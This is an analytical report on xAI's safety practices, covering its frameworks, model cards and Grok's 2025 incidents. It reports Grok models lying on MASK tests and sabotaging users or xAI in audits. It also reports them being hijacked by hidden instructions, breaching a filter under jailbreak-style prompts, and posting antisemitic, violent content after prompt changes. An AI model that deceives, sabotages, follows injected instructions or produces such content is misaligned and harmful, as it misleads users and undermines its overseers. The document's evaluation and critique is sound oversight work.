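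xAI was less cautious with pictures. Along with Grok-2 it offered subscribers FLUX.1, an image generator made by the German company Black Forest Labs. They were soon posting realistic scenes involving Trump, Kamala Harris and other public figures, less than three months before the election. The headline in InfoKomputer, an Indonesian technology magazine, warned that the images were open to misuse.

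xAI could have blamed the supplier for the loose limits, but four months later it replaced FLUX.1 with Aurora, and the limits remained loose. According to TechRadar's *Grok accidentally releases a new AI image maker for a little while*, nudity was apparently the only thing that Aurora would not show during its first appearance. If so, xAI was able to block a category of image when it wanted to, and its leniency about public figures was probably deliberate. Its marketing points the same way. The Decoder (2024) reproduced a comparison that xAI had made, in which Google's and OpenAI's generators refused to draw Musk and the others complied. xAI was using its competitors' caution to advertise its own product.

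The evidence from these two years suggests that Grok's text was less permissive than Musk's slogans implied, while its images were more permissive than those of its largest competitors. Aurora came out after the election, so an expectation of political protection might explain its permissiveness. That explanation is less plausible for FLUX.1, which came out while Biden was president and the election result was uncertain.

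### Pledges and corporate status

Three sets of voluntary promises were open to at least some American developers before 2025, and xAI joined one of them.

The first came from the White House in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the Biden administration that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities and publish reports on the most powerful ones. Fortune (2025) notes that xAI did not publicly agree to these commitments. It had launched publicly only nine days before the ceremony, so its absence that month means little. But it also did not join when eight more companies did in September 2023, or when Apple did in July 2024. The promise to publish applied to models that surpassed the best available in July 2023. Grok-1 fell short of that standard on xAI's own figures, but Grok-2 probably met it, so xAI would have had to publish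 a report in August 2024 if it had signed.

xAI did sign the second set, the Seoul commitments. It had no frontier safety framework at the end of 2024, but it wasn't yet late.

The third arrangement involved the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within the Commerce Department to test advanced models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. xAI made no such agreement that year, and neither did Google or Meta.

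xAI gave up a different kind of obligation in the month of the Seoul summit. As a public-benefit corporation, it had to have an outsider assess its effect on society and the environment every year and to publish a report, as The Decoder explained when the company was new. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, relaying an investigation by the broadcaster CNBC, reports that xAI ended this status in May 2024 and had never delivered such a report. It told so few people that Musk's own lawyer still called xAI a public-benefit corporation a year later. At the time of the change, Musk was suing OpenAI over its turn towards profit.

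The change probably made little difference to model testing, because the status imposed no safety standard and xAI had held it for little more than a year. It is better evidence of the company's attitude to disclosure. xAI was legally required to publish an account of itself, apparently did not do so, and then removed the requirement without announcing it. All this happened while Biden was president and before Musk had endorsed anyone.

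### The ratings of 2024

Two organisations graded xAI that autumn and winter. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated six developers on their red-teaming and their strategies for anticipating and reducing risks. Chow (2024) reported in the TIME article *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* that xAI came last with 0 out of 5. Anthropic came first with 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate". SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak", and Meta and the French company Mistral "very weak".

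In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), published in December, seven experts graded six companies in six areas of safety. xAI received a D-, according to United Nations University, while Meta received an F, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+ each, and Anthropic a C. In the full report, *AI Safety Index 2024*, the panel judged that no company had an adequate strategy for keeping very advanced systems under human control. Hostility to Musk is unlikely to explain xAI's low grade, since he had given the institute $10 million in 2015 and signed the pause letter it organised.

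These grades partly reflect the release record, because outside raters depend heavily on what a company publishes and cannot give credit for tests they have not heard of. A score of zero may mean that xAI tested almost nothing, or that it tested something and did not share the results. The grades are still useful for comparing companies. One panel placed Meta below xAI, although Meta had published far more research and had no owner close to Trump in 2024. A developer could therefore score very badly that year without any political protection.

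### A young company with weaker models

A poor record in 2023 and 2024 does not by itself predict a poor one in 2025. xAI was only 21 months old at the end of 2024. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, more than two years after it was founded, and OpenAI took eight years to publish one. New companies hire engineers before they hire people to write policies. A model that can do little harm also needs less testing, and for most of this period xAI's models were less capable than the best ones. In March 2024, The Decoder still placed Grok-1.5 behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

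If xAI had been maturing, its safety reporting should have grown as its models improved. The benchmark tables in its announcements allow a rough check of this. MATH is a set of competition problems for school students, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Behind the best competitor on MATH | Behind the best competitor on MMLU | Safety testing that xAI reported |
|---|---|---|---|
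| Grok-1, November 2023 | 18.6 points | 13.4 points | Adversarial testing by early users, without results |
| Grok-1.5, March 2024 | 10.4 points | 5.5 points | None |
| Grok-2, August 2024 | 0.5 points | 1.2 points | None |

xAI chose the tests and the competitors, and the testing conditions varied, so the exact gaps mean little. The direction is clear enough. In nine months the company went from well behind to nearly level, while its reporting on safety went from half a sentence to nothing. The excuse of weaker models is sound for Grok-1 and had mostly expired by Grok-2. It keeps some force even then, because the best models of August 2024 were not very dangerous by their makers' own tests. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyberattacks and for biological weapons. A similar model from xAI would probably have earned similar results, but the company published nothing that would let anyone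 check.

Lack of means is also a poor excuse. By December 2024 xAI had raised more than $12 billion and built one of the world's largest computing clusters, in Memphis, in 122 days. It also had access to expert advice. From July 2023 its website named Dan Hendrycks as an adviser. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047. The earlier companies' slowness only partly excuses xAI, which by 2024 could copy frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written.

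At the end of 2024 there was still reason to expect xAI's safety practice to improve. The company had promised a safety framework by February 2025, and it was beginning to sell Grok to businesses, which tend to ask suppliers for documentation. Other developers had become more open as they grew. But Musk seemed likely to keep adjusting Grok's politics and resisting limits on the text and images it could produce, since he regarded that as the purpose of the product and was unlikely to change his mind.

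The record supports the first premise of the continuity explanation more strongly for publication than for testing. xAI was already releasing models with almost no safety documentation before Musk had a political ally, so political proximity cannot have started that practice. How much the company tested privately before 2025 is unknown, so a cut in testing after January 2025 would be hard to detect.

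## The safety documents xAI has published

xAI met the Seoul deadline with an unfinished document. On 10 February 2025, as the Paris summit opened, xAI published an eight-page draft of its Risk Management Framework (RMF). Its limits on risk were only examples, each with a letter where the final number would go, and the company planned to release an updated version within three months.

The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development". That excluded Grok 3, which xAI released a week later. In a note on training data in a later framework, xAI (2025) dated the start of training for Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1 to about September 2024. Of the models it listed, only Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, began training after the draft appeared. The dates are approximate, since xAI gave the same month for four models. If they are roughly right, the draft would have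 covered nothing that xAI released in the next nine months.

On 20 February xAI issued a second, almost identical draft. It added an exemption allowing Grok to answer a dangerous request if the information was already easy to find, for instance through an internet search. The exemption is sensible for a single fact but less so for a weapon, because one of the main dangers of a chatbot is that it can quickly assemble facts that are easy to find separately.

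The three-month deadline passed on 10 May, or on 20 May counting from the second draft, and xAI published nothing on either date. Musk was still in office on both dates. xAI published the full version on 20 August, 102 days after the 10 May deadline.

### Grok 4's missing card

Before then, xAI had released a far more capable model, Grok 4, which Musk and his staff presented in an hour-long demonstration on the evening of 9 July 2025. Musk called it smarter than almost all graduate students. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) pointed out that nobody mentioned the antisemitic posts Grok had written the day before. Eight days after the demonstration, xAI had still not published a model card. In *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) wrote that xAI claimed to have evaluated the model internally but gave no details.

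xAI published the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) on 20 August, the same day as the full RMF and six weeks after the model's launch. The card is much fuller than anything the company had published before, and its results make the delay harder to excuse. With safeguards removed, Grok 4 correctly answered 60 per cent of the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, and the version on the web answered 71 per cent. Expert virologists average about 22 per cent. xAI called biology its area of highest concern. It also disclosed that earlier generations of Grok had been willing to help with serious crimes and were easy to hijack with hidden instructions. None of its announcements in 2023 and 2024 had mentioned these problems.

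The card is poor evidence of how safe Grok 4 was at launch, because xAI described the model's safeguards as they stood on 20 August. The main ones were a system prompt that told Grok which requests to refuse and filters that blocked questions about biological and chemical weapons. xAI did not say when it added either one, so it's unclear what, if anything, prevented a user from getting dangerous help with virology at launch on 9 July.

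xAI judged the overall risk to be low, partly because outside testers had found that Grok 4 was worse than a human professional at carrying out a complete cyberattack. It did not name the testers.

### From draft to policy

The RMF covered the models that people were actually using, but it was looser than the draft in several other ways.

| Subject | Drafts, February 2025 | RMF, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
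| Models covered | Future models not yet in development | xAI's models generally, including current ones |
| Dangerous knowledge | Example limits on six public tests of biology and hacking | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries |
| Deception | Example limit: lies on fewer than half of MASK questions | Same limit, now adopted |
| Power-seeking and resistance to correction | Four example limits | No limit |
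| External red teams | Promised | Not promised |
| Users exempt from refusals | Vetted users such as safety auditors | Also large business customers under contract |
| Imminent threats | xAI "would" notify police and shut systems down | xAI "may" do so |

The change in the limits on dangerous knowledge looks worse than it was. The draft's example limit for the virology test was 15 per cent, a quarter of what Grok 4 later scored. But xAI wrote in the draft that safeguards were adequate only if scores stayed within the limits, so it evidently meant to test Grok with its safeguards on, which should make it refuse many of the questions. The example limit on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology supports this reading, since it was 65 per cent even though xAI noted in the same table that GPT-4 had scored 82 per cent.

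In its place, xAI (2025) adopted a more direct measure. With SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it wrote a private set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it set a limit of 1 in 20 on the share of restricted questions that Grok answers. Experts from SecureBio and three other bodies also helped it identify five steps towards a weapon, from planning to laboratory methods, at which filters should block Grok's help. This is the most substantial part of the RMF. The new test measures whether Grok gives help that it should withhold, whereas a low score on a virology test might only mean that it refuses legitimate researchers. However, outsiders can't repeat the test because it is private. For hacking, xAI dropped the numerical limits and relied on Grok's general policy of refusing to help criminals.

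xAI dropped the draft's limits on power-seeking without replacing them. Researchers can estimate a model's preferences by making it choose between many pairs of outcomes, and then check whether it tends to prefer those in which it has more power. One of the draft's example limits required the correlation between the model's preferences and coercive power to be below zero, meaning that the model should tend to prefer outcomes in which it has less power over people by force. Another set a minimum score for accepting correction. These methods were new, which might have been a fair reason to drop them, but xAI gave no reason. It called scenarios of losing control "speculative" and added a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, without setting a limit for it.

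The list of emergency steps also became weaker. In the draft, xAI "would immediately notify" the police and other agencies of an imminent threat, block the accounts involved and shut down a system that made catastrophe materially more likely. The sentence introducing the list contained the word "potentially", so the draft did not fully commit xAI to these steps. In the RMF, xAI "may" take each of them, and it decides whether calling the police is warranted.

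xAI also wrote that it had assessed its models in real-world settings and found no high levels of "concerning propensities". It described public scrutiny on X as a way of spotting and fixing problems quickly. Six weeks earlier Grok had praised Hitler there, which the RMF does not mention.

Even so, the RMF was probably an improvement on the draft. It was looser, but it constrained xAI more because it covered Grok 4, while the draft covered no existing model. xAI also kept the draft's provision that employees could report breaches anonymously and without retaliation.

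### The limit on lying

The only numerical limit for loss of control applied to MASK, a set of 1,000 questions. The tester puts the model in a situation where lying is useful, then asks about the same matter neutrally in a separate conversation to learn what it believes, and compares the two answers. An answer counts as a lie only if the model's belief is consistent and its answer under pressure plainly contradicts that belief.

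Under the RMF, a model had to lie on fewer than half of the 1,000 questions, so one that lied 499 times could still qualify for release. Grok 4, at 43 per cent, lied about 430 times. The 1,000 questions include those that the model evades or has no settled belief about, so the limit allows a higher rate of lying on the rest. A model with settled beliefs about 800 of the questions, for example, could lie on 499 of them, or 62 per cent, and still meet the limit.

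xAI exceeded this limit almost at once. TechDevNotes' *Grok Code Fast 1* reproduces the company's announcement of that programming model on 28 August, eight days after the date on the RMF. xAI had already put the model into public use under the codename "sonic" the previous week, so the breach may have begun within days of the policy's publication. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the dishonesty rate is 71.9 per cent, or 719 lies in 1,000 questions.

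xAI gave reasons for not being worried. It suggested that safety training was partly responsible, because the training taught the model to answer every request that showed no clear intent to do something prohibited. It did not expect many people to use a programming model as a general assistant. And it judged the model's overall risk to be low, since the model knew less than Grok 4 about weapons and hacking.

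The point about training is plausible, since a model that lies because its instructions push it to is less alarming than one that deceives people for its own ends. The point about usage is weaker, because xAI had written in the same card that people could use the model for general conversation, which was why it ran the test at all. Users of a programming agent also have to rely on its account of the files it has edited and the commands it has run. Another result in the card should have caused more concern. In testing, attacks that used hidden instructions to turn the model against its user succeeded 26.9 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for Grok 4.

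The RMF allowed that a model's benefits might outweigh its risks on a particular test, which gave xAI a possible defence. xAI did not use it, and the card does not mention the RMF or the limit. A month later, Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported that the release had violated the policy and linked the case to SB 53, which Governor Newsom had just signed.

A less publicised breach followed on 19 September. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 47 per cent when the model reasons before answering and 63 per cent when it does not. The rates fell to 21 and 54 per cent when xAI added a few sentences to the system prompt telling Grok to be truthful. xAI left those sentences out of the prompt it deployed and recommended that customers add them where truthfulness was especially important, although it had claimed in the RMF that its system prompts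 directly instructed its models not to deceive users.

Grok 4.1 narrowly brought xAI back within the limit in November. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports scores of 49 per cent with reasoning and 46 per cent without. xAI cited the RMF in the cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, which met the limit, but not in the cards for the two models that breached it. This may be a coincidence, since none of the four cards mentions the limit.

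### Does MASK measure the right thing?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, objected to both the choice of test and the number. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, published there, he argued that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", the danger that a powerful model pursues aims its developers did not intend. He concluded that the RMF would reduce risk very little. He also found xAI's plans for preventing misuse disappointing, but thought this mattered less because they addressed only a fraction of the danger.

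The objection is strong because the MASK scenarios pressure a model to lie openly, usually on someone else's behalf. Developers should fear most a model that behaves well in a test and deceives them later, when it has something to gain, and such a model could get a perfect score. A harmless model could also get a very bad score because it follows every instruction, including an instruction to lie.

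MASK is still useful because it is public and cheap, and because it can be run on other developers' models too. Engineers also have less reason to trust a model's explanations of its behavior if it readily contradicts its own beliefs. These are reasons to report the score, but they hardly justify making it the only numerical test of whether a model might escape human control.

After Grok Code Fast 1 came out, Stein-Perlman added a postscript to the version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* on the forum LessWrong. He called xAI's reasons excuses and questioned how the company could treat programming agents as a minor concern for loss of control. The question is a good one because most scenarios for losing control involve a model that can write and run its own code.

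xAI had not replied when he republished the criticism in September 2025, and he had heard no disagreement from anyone else. The company's later testing did move in the direction he wanted. For Grok 4.20, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes an automated audit that puts the model in elaborate situations and checks whether it sabotages its user or xAI. It acted against its user in 14 per cent of the relevant scenarios and against xAI in 4 per cent, compared with 23 and 12 per cent for Grok 4. Outside evaluators also tested an early version for deception and scheming. xAI did not name them or publish their findings.

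### The frameworks of December 2025 and June 2026

xAI called the RMF's successor of 30 December 2025 the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (FAIF), close to the term that SB 53 uses for such a policy. xAI stated on the first page that it complied with the law, which it cited by its full title. It also adopted the law's definition of catastrophe, which halved the RMF's threshold of a hundred deaths and counted serious injuries as well.

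Most of the other additions cover subjects that SB 53 requires in a framework. xAI listed the technical standards it consulted and described how it protected model weights. It assigned periodic audits to its "risk owners", the staff responsible for particular dangers. It said it would consider whether a model might evade oversight before using it extensively inside the company. Elsewhere it copied the August text so closely that a footnote and a page number from the RMF ended up in the middle of a paragraph. It kept both numerical limits and every "may" in the list of emergency steps.

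SB 53 made those limits legally enforceable, so from January 2026 another release like Grok Code Fast 1 could have led to a penalty. xAI removed the limits six months later.

The new version took effect on 30 June 2026, a month before EU fines became possible. xAI (2026) organised it around the safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice, which it cited in two footnotes. xAI took four areas of risk from the Code: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The new version no longer referred to SB 53 by name.

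In some respects this is the firmest of the documents. xAI promised to develop, sell or use a model only if it judged the systemic risks acceptable, and to carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year. It removed the clause that allowed benefits to outweigh a bad test result and the exemption for large business customers. It also acknowledged that the best models could already give real help to people planning cyberattacks. It had previously relied on refusals, and it now added tests, filters and monitoring.

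The published text, however, contains no numerical limits and names no tests. xAI refers to "risk tiers" without saying where any of them begins, so a reader can't tell what result would stop a release. xAI also removed the passages about notifying the police of an imminent threat and protecting whistleblowers, and promised instead to report incidents to the authorities where the law requires it.

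The EU Code calls for tiers that a developer can measure, so it does not explain why the numbers are missing. xAI may have given figures to the Commission privately. It also had a legal reason to leave them out of the public version, because a company that must obey its own policy runs less risk if the policy contains nothing precise enough to break. Whatever the reason, outsiders can no longer compare a published score with a published limit, as Stein-Perlman did in 2025.

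### Model cards from Grok 4 to Grok 4.7

xAI's *Trust & Safety* page claims that the company publishes a detailed card for each of its frontier models. In the table, "virology" is the share of questions in the Virology Capabilities Test that the model answered correctly, and "hijacking" is the share of attempts to redirect it with hidden instructions that succeeded.

| Model | Public release | Date of card | Selected results | Outside safety testers |
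|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | MASK 43%; virology 60–71%; hijacking 2% | Cyber testers, unnamed |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 28 August 2025, after a trial under a codename | 26 August 2025 | MASK 71.9%; virology 28.7%; hijacking 26.9% | None named |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | MASK 47% with reasoning, 63% without; virology 54.5%; hijacking 0–3% | None named |
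| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | MASK 49% with reasoning, 46% without; virology 61%; hijacking 1–5% | None named |
| Grok 4.20 | By 10 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Modified MASK 27%; virology 54%; hijacking 33% | Refusal and deception testers, unnamed |
| Grok 4.3 | By July 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Grok 4.5 | By 14 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | Virology 65.5%; complied with 0.73% of harmful requests under attack | Unclear |
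| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026, revised 17 August | MASK, self-harm and hacking results corrected in the revision | LatchBio, after release |
| Grok 4.7 | By autumn 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

After Grok 4, xAI published a model card for each of its next three models by the day it announced them. With Grok 4.20, xAI again released a model before its card. On 7 April 2026, xAI wrote that the model was already available in its web and mobile apps. The exact delay is uncertain. *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push*, an article by the training company AI CERTs and not a strong source, dates the model's release to developers to 10 March, which would make the card four weeks late. xAI may have released the model to consumers in February, but this is unconfirmed. SB 53 was already in force when Grok 4.20 came out, and xAI probably missed the law's transparency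 requirement, unless it had published another report that met the requirement or the law did not cover the model.

The series may also have gaps. Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* lists Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7 among the models for sale, but it is unclear whether xAI issued a card for either. If it issued neither, its claim to cover every frontier model is true only if it does not count these two as frontier models.

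Some of the published results were wrong. In the cards for Grok 4 and later models, xAI reported that Grok refused practically every harmful request, and it said the Grok 4 test covered six languages. While preparing the Grok 4.1 card, xAI found that it had scored only the English prompts. Across all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 7 per cent of the harmful requests when it reasoned first and 5 per cent when it did not. xAI deserves some credit for disclosing the mistake, but the published results for Grok 4 don't show how often it answered harmful requests in Arabic or Chinese.

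The Grok 4.1 card also included figures for the filter meant to block questions about biological and chemical weapons. The filter missed 3 per cent of restricted biology questions, which is within the RMF's limit of 5 per cent. When users added instructions designed to fool it, the filter missed 20 per cent, four times the limit. xAI had never specified whether the limit applied to users who try to get around the safeguards, though the filter most needs to stop those users. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI wrote that its filter refused almost all such direct questions, but gave no figure.

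Hidden instructions became a serious problem again with Grok 4.20. Attacks succeeded in 33 per cent of tests, compared with 5 per cent or less for Grok 4.1. The model also carried out 30 per cent of openly malicious tasks as an agent, about twice the rate for Grok 4. xAI compared Grok 4.20 with Grok 4 in the card's other tables but not in the one reporting these results, and it wrote that safety training had greatly improved the system's robustness. That may be true compared with the same model before that training, but a customer choosing between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 would have concluded from these figures that the newer model was less robust.

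xAI also wrote in the card that Grok 4.20, like Grok 4.1, did worse than people on a test of planning genetic cloning experiments, but the card's own table shows that Grok 4.20 scored 67 per cent against a human average of 60. The sentence is almost identical to one in the Grok 4.1 card, so the error was probably careless copying rather than concealment. Still, a safety report should note when a model first outperforms people at a skill relevant to biological weapons.

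xAI changed the focus of its model cards with Grok 4.5. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) states that its main purpose is to describe what the model can do, and its first part compares the model with competitors on programming, office work and research. The safety tests cover more subjects than before, including child safety, self-harm and weapons. According to xAI, Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73 per cent of harmful requests even when users tried a wide range of tricks, which is a good result if the tests were realistic.

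Its treatment of biology is less convincing. xAI described the model's knowledge as "solid but sub-threshold" two weeks after removing every numerical threshold from its public framework. It also reported a score of 90.9 per cent on the multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, apparently with the safeguards on. The first draft of the RMF gave 65 per cent as an example limit for that test. xAI never adopted that number, and a high multiple-choice score does not show that a model can provide a usable recipe, but xAI has not published an explanation of what threshold replaced it.

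Comparing models over time is difficult because xAI kept changing the tests. It used a modified version of MASK for Grok 4.20 and one it called "rectified" for Grok 4.5, so the fall from 43 to 27 per cent may partly reflect easier or cleaner questions. The average political bias score rose from 0.36 for Grok 4 to at least 0.79 for Grok 4 Fast, on a scale where 1 means significant bias in every pair of answers, but the Grok 4.1 card left this test out. Five days after releasing Grok 4.6, xAI corrected several results in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), including those for MASK and self-harm. It recorded the changes in a public log, which it had not done for earlier cards.

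Outside testing of xAI's models improved late. Until the summer of 2026, xAI had never named an organisation that had tested a finished model for safety. On 1 September, the biology software company LatchBio published its own analysis of Grok 4.6. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that Grok was the best of the models tested at refusing disguised hazardous tasks while still completing ordinary biological work. This is xAI's summary of a favourable result, and it came almost three weeks after the release. Still, readers know who did the testing, which they did not in 2025.

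### Washington, Brussels or Sacramento

xAI's documents became fuller after Musk's break with Trump, as the insulation explanation predicts, but the details fit it poorly. Five weeks into the quarrel, xAI released Grok 4 without a card. The card and the RMF came eighteen days after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, and xAI noted in the card that its tests covered the versions available to customers, "including in the EU". It had little reason to add those words unless someone there was thinking about European law. Journalists had also been criticising the missing card for a month. And since experts from four outside bodies had helped with the RMF, some of the work may well have begun before the quarrel.

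The wording of the RMF also counts against the insulation explanation. In August 2025, when xAI could count on less protection from Washington than at any other time that year, it dropped the limits on power-seeking and changed "would" to "may". A company that felt newly exposed might have published a policy for appearances, but it had less reason to weaken promises it had already drafted.

The missed deadline of 10 May is better evidence that political proximity insulated xAI, because Musk was in office and xAI faced no visible consequences for missing it. But the deadline was unenforceable under any president, and xAI had apparently skipped its public-benefit report under Biden too.

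xAI at first published more after Musk began returning to favour in the autumn of 2025, although his improved position should have let it publish less. SB 53 almost completely explains the December framework, but not the model cards for Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1, which came out before the law took effect. European rules are also a weak explanation for the cards, because they mostly require documents for regulators and business customers, not for the public. Criticism over Grok 4 and demands from corporate buyers are likelier reasons, though no published evidence confirms either.

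The lapses of 2026 fit the insulation explanation better. xAI published the Grok 4.20 model card late and removed the numerical limits, both while Musk was again close to Trump. But the authorities with the most reason to object, California's attorney general and the European Commission, do not answer to Trump.

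## The extremist outputs of 2025

Most of Grok's notorious failures of 2025 came after someone changed the instructions of a model already in public use, so model cards could not have caught them. xAI blamed unauthorised edits in February and May and obsolete code in July. These cases are therefore better evidence of its daily controls than its published policies are.

### February: sources on Musk and Trump

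Less than a week after Grok 3's release, X users noticed a line in its system prompt that told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The line applied to Grok's searches, so it would have kept the two men out of any answer about who spreads false claims. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, the co-founder who led xAI's engineering, said on X that an employee had added the line without asking anyone. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". xAI removed the line after users complained, and Babuschkin said that Musk "was not involved at any point".

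Outsiders could see the line, but they can't confirm who wrote it or what Musk knew. xAI's explanation is plausible. The previous week, users had posted screenshots of Grok saying that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty, so xAI's staff had a new reason to worry about how it described them. But the explanation is a poor defence, because it means one recent hire could change what a public chatbot told people about the president without anyone else's approval.

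Babuschkin thought the discovery showed that the system was working because xAI kept its prompts open, but xAI began publishing them only after the next incident. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that the prompt also barred Grok from revealing it, which Babuschkin described as a precaution against Grok quoting it by accident.

### May: "white genocide"

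At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X. The account began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers, in reply to questions that Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide* calls innocuous. xAI stopped the replies within hours. In a statement quoted by the South African news site IT-Online, the company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke its internal policies.

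xAI disclosed neither the wording nor the culprit. When users asked, Grok replied that its creators had told it to treat the genocide as real and racially motivated. That is weak evidence, because a chatbot can invent an account of its own instructions. The subject itself is suggestive. Musk grew up in South Africa and had promoted the claim, and a month earlier Grok had contradicted him, saying that no trustworthy source supported it. The Trump administration was also admitting white South Africans as refugees that month. An employee who shared Musk's opinion, or wanted to please him, had a motive, but so did Musk.

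Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, saying that "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that the company attributed these replies to the same edit, but The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had not clarified whether they were connected. If Grok wrote the replies after xAI had removed the edit, the edit cannot have caused them directly.

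This time xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised to stop employees from editing a prompt without review and to have a team watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The promise to require review was not entirely new, because xAI already had a review process for prompts and someone had got around it, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) notes. Publishing the prompts was a real gain, because outsiders could now compare one version with the next.

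### July: praise of Hitler

On 17 June Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this a "major fail", accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it. Gizmodo's *Elon says he's working to fix Grok after AI disagrees with him* (2025) reproduces the exchange. On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly.

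Over that holiday weekend, xAI added two instructions to Grok's published prompt, telling it to treat opinions from the media as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims, according to the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Some antisemitic replies followed almost immediately. MS NOW's opinion column *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* quotes a weekend thread in which Grok said that Jewish executives "still dominate" the major film studios and linked this to progressive themes in their films. NBC News had found that Grok criticised such claims as antisemitic myths before the update. Chatbots' answers vary, so one pair of replies is weak evidence of a change, but by the morning of 8 July other users were also accusing Grok of a renewed tilt to the right, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

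Later that day, Grok recommended Hitler as a man who would "spot the pattern" in supposed hatred of white people, drew attention to Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler", after a villain in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. It also described breaking into a Minnesota policy researcher's home and raping him. In some cases users had not asked for Nazi references, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Authorities in Poland and Turkey responded to Grok's insults against their countries' leaders. xAI switched off the account's text replies at 3.13 p.m. Pacific time.

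Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI apologised late on 11 July and published a much fuller explanation than it had in February or May.

### How old instructions produced new posts

xAI traced the posts to a change "upstream" of the model, in the software that gathers the text for the model to read. *Groks instructies*, a page on a personal website, reproduces the company's statement at length. In combination with what is generally known about language models, it suggests the following sequence:

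1. A user tags Grok in a post on X. The software collects that post and others in the thread, and joins them to the system prompt.
2. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update made the software add a set of instructions that xAI had retired. They described Grok as "maximally based", slang for openly rejecting liberal opinion, and as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
3. Further lines told Grok to reflect the "tone, context and language" of the post and to answer "just like a human". It was to keep the reply engaging and not repeat information already in the post.
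4. The model wrote a reply that fitted all of this text. In a thread full of antisemitic jokes, matching the tone meant making another one, and the ban on repetition encouraged it to go further. The line about causing offence removed a reason to hold back.
5. Grok's reply then became part of the thread. When another user answered and tagged Grok again, the model could read its own extreme post as an example of the tone to match.

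xAI did not have to retrain the model for any of this to happen. A model trained on a large part of the internet can already imitate an extremist, just as it can imitate a lawyer. Its later training and its system prompt normally steer it towards a polite voice, and new instructions can steer it elsewhere while every one of its parameters stays the same.

xAI said it found the harmful lines through ablations, experiments in which engineers remove parts of a system to see which ones matter. It blamed the line about political correctness and the two about tone and human-like replies, a list that Willison (2025) reproduced on 12 July. xAI released no data from the experiments, and its own account is the only source for their result, the time of the update and the claim that the old instructions came back by accident. Outsiders could see what Grok posted and when the replies stopped.

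The statement also does not explain what Grok wrote about Jewish control of Hollywood during the weekend. It dates the problem from the night of 7 July, but over the weekend only the deliberate changes to the prompt were in force. Those changes may have been enough to produce the milder antisemitic replies, and the obsolete instructions may then have made them much worse. xAI evidently suspected the published prompt too, because it removed the line about politically incorrect claims after the posts, but it did not list that line among the causes.

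Search results could also have contributed. *No Grok No*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, examined a partisan answer about the American economy and suggested that Grok had taken its view from a few sources it found online, which would mean that the prompt mattered less than the search results. This explanation fits answers to factual questions better than it fits the "MechaHitler" posts.

### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

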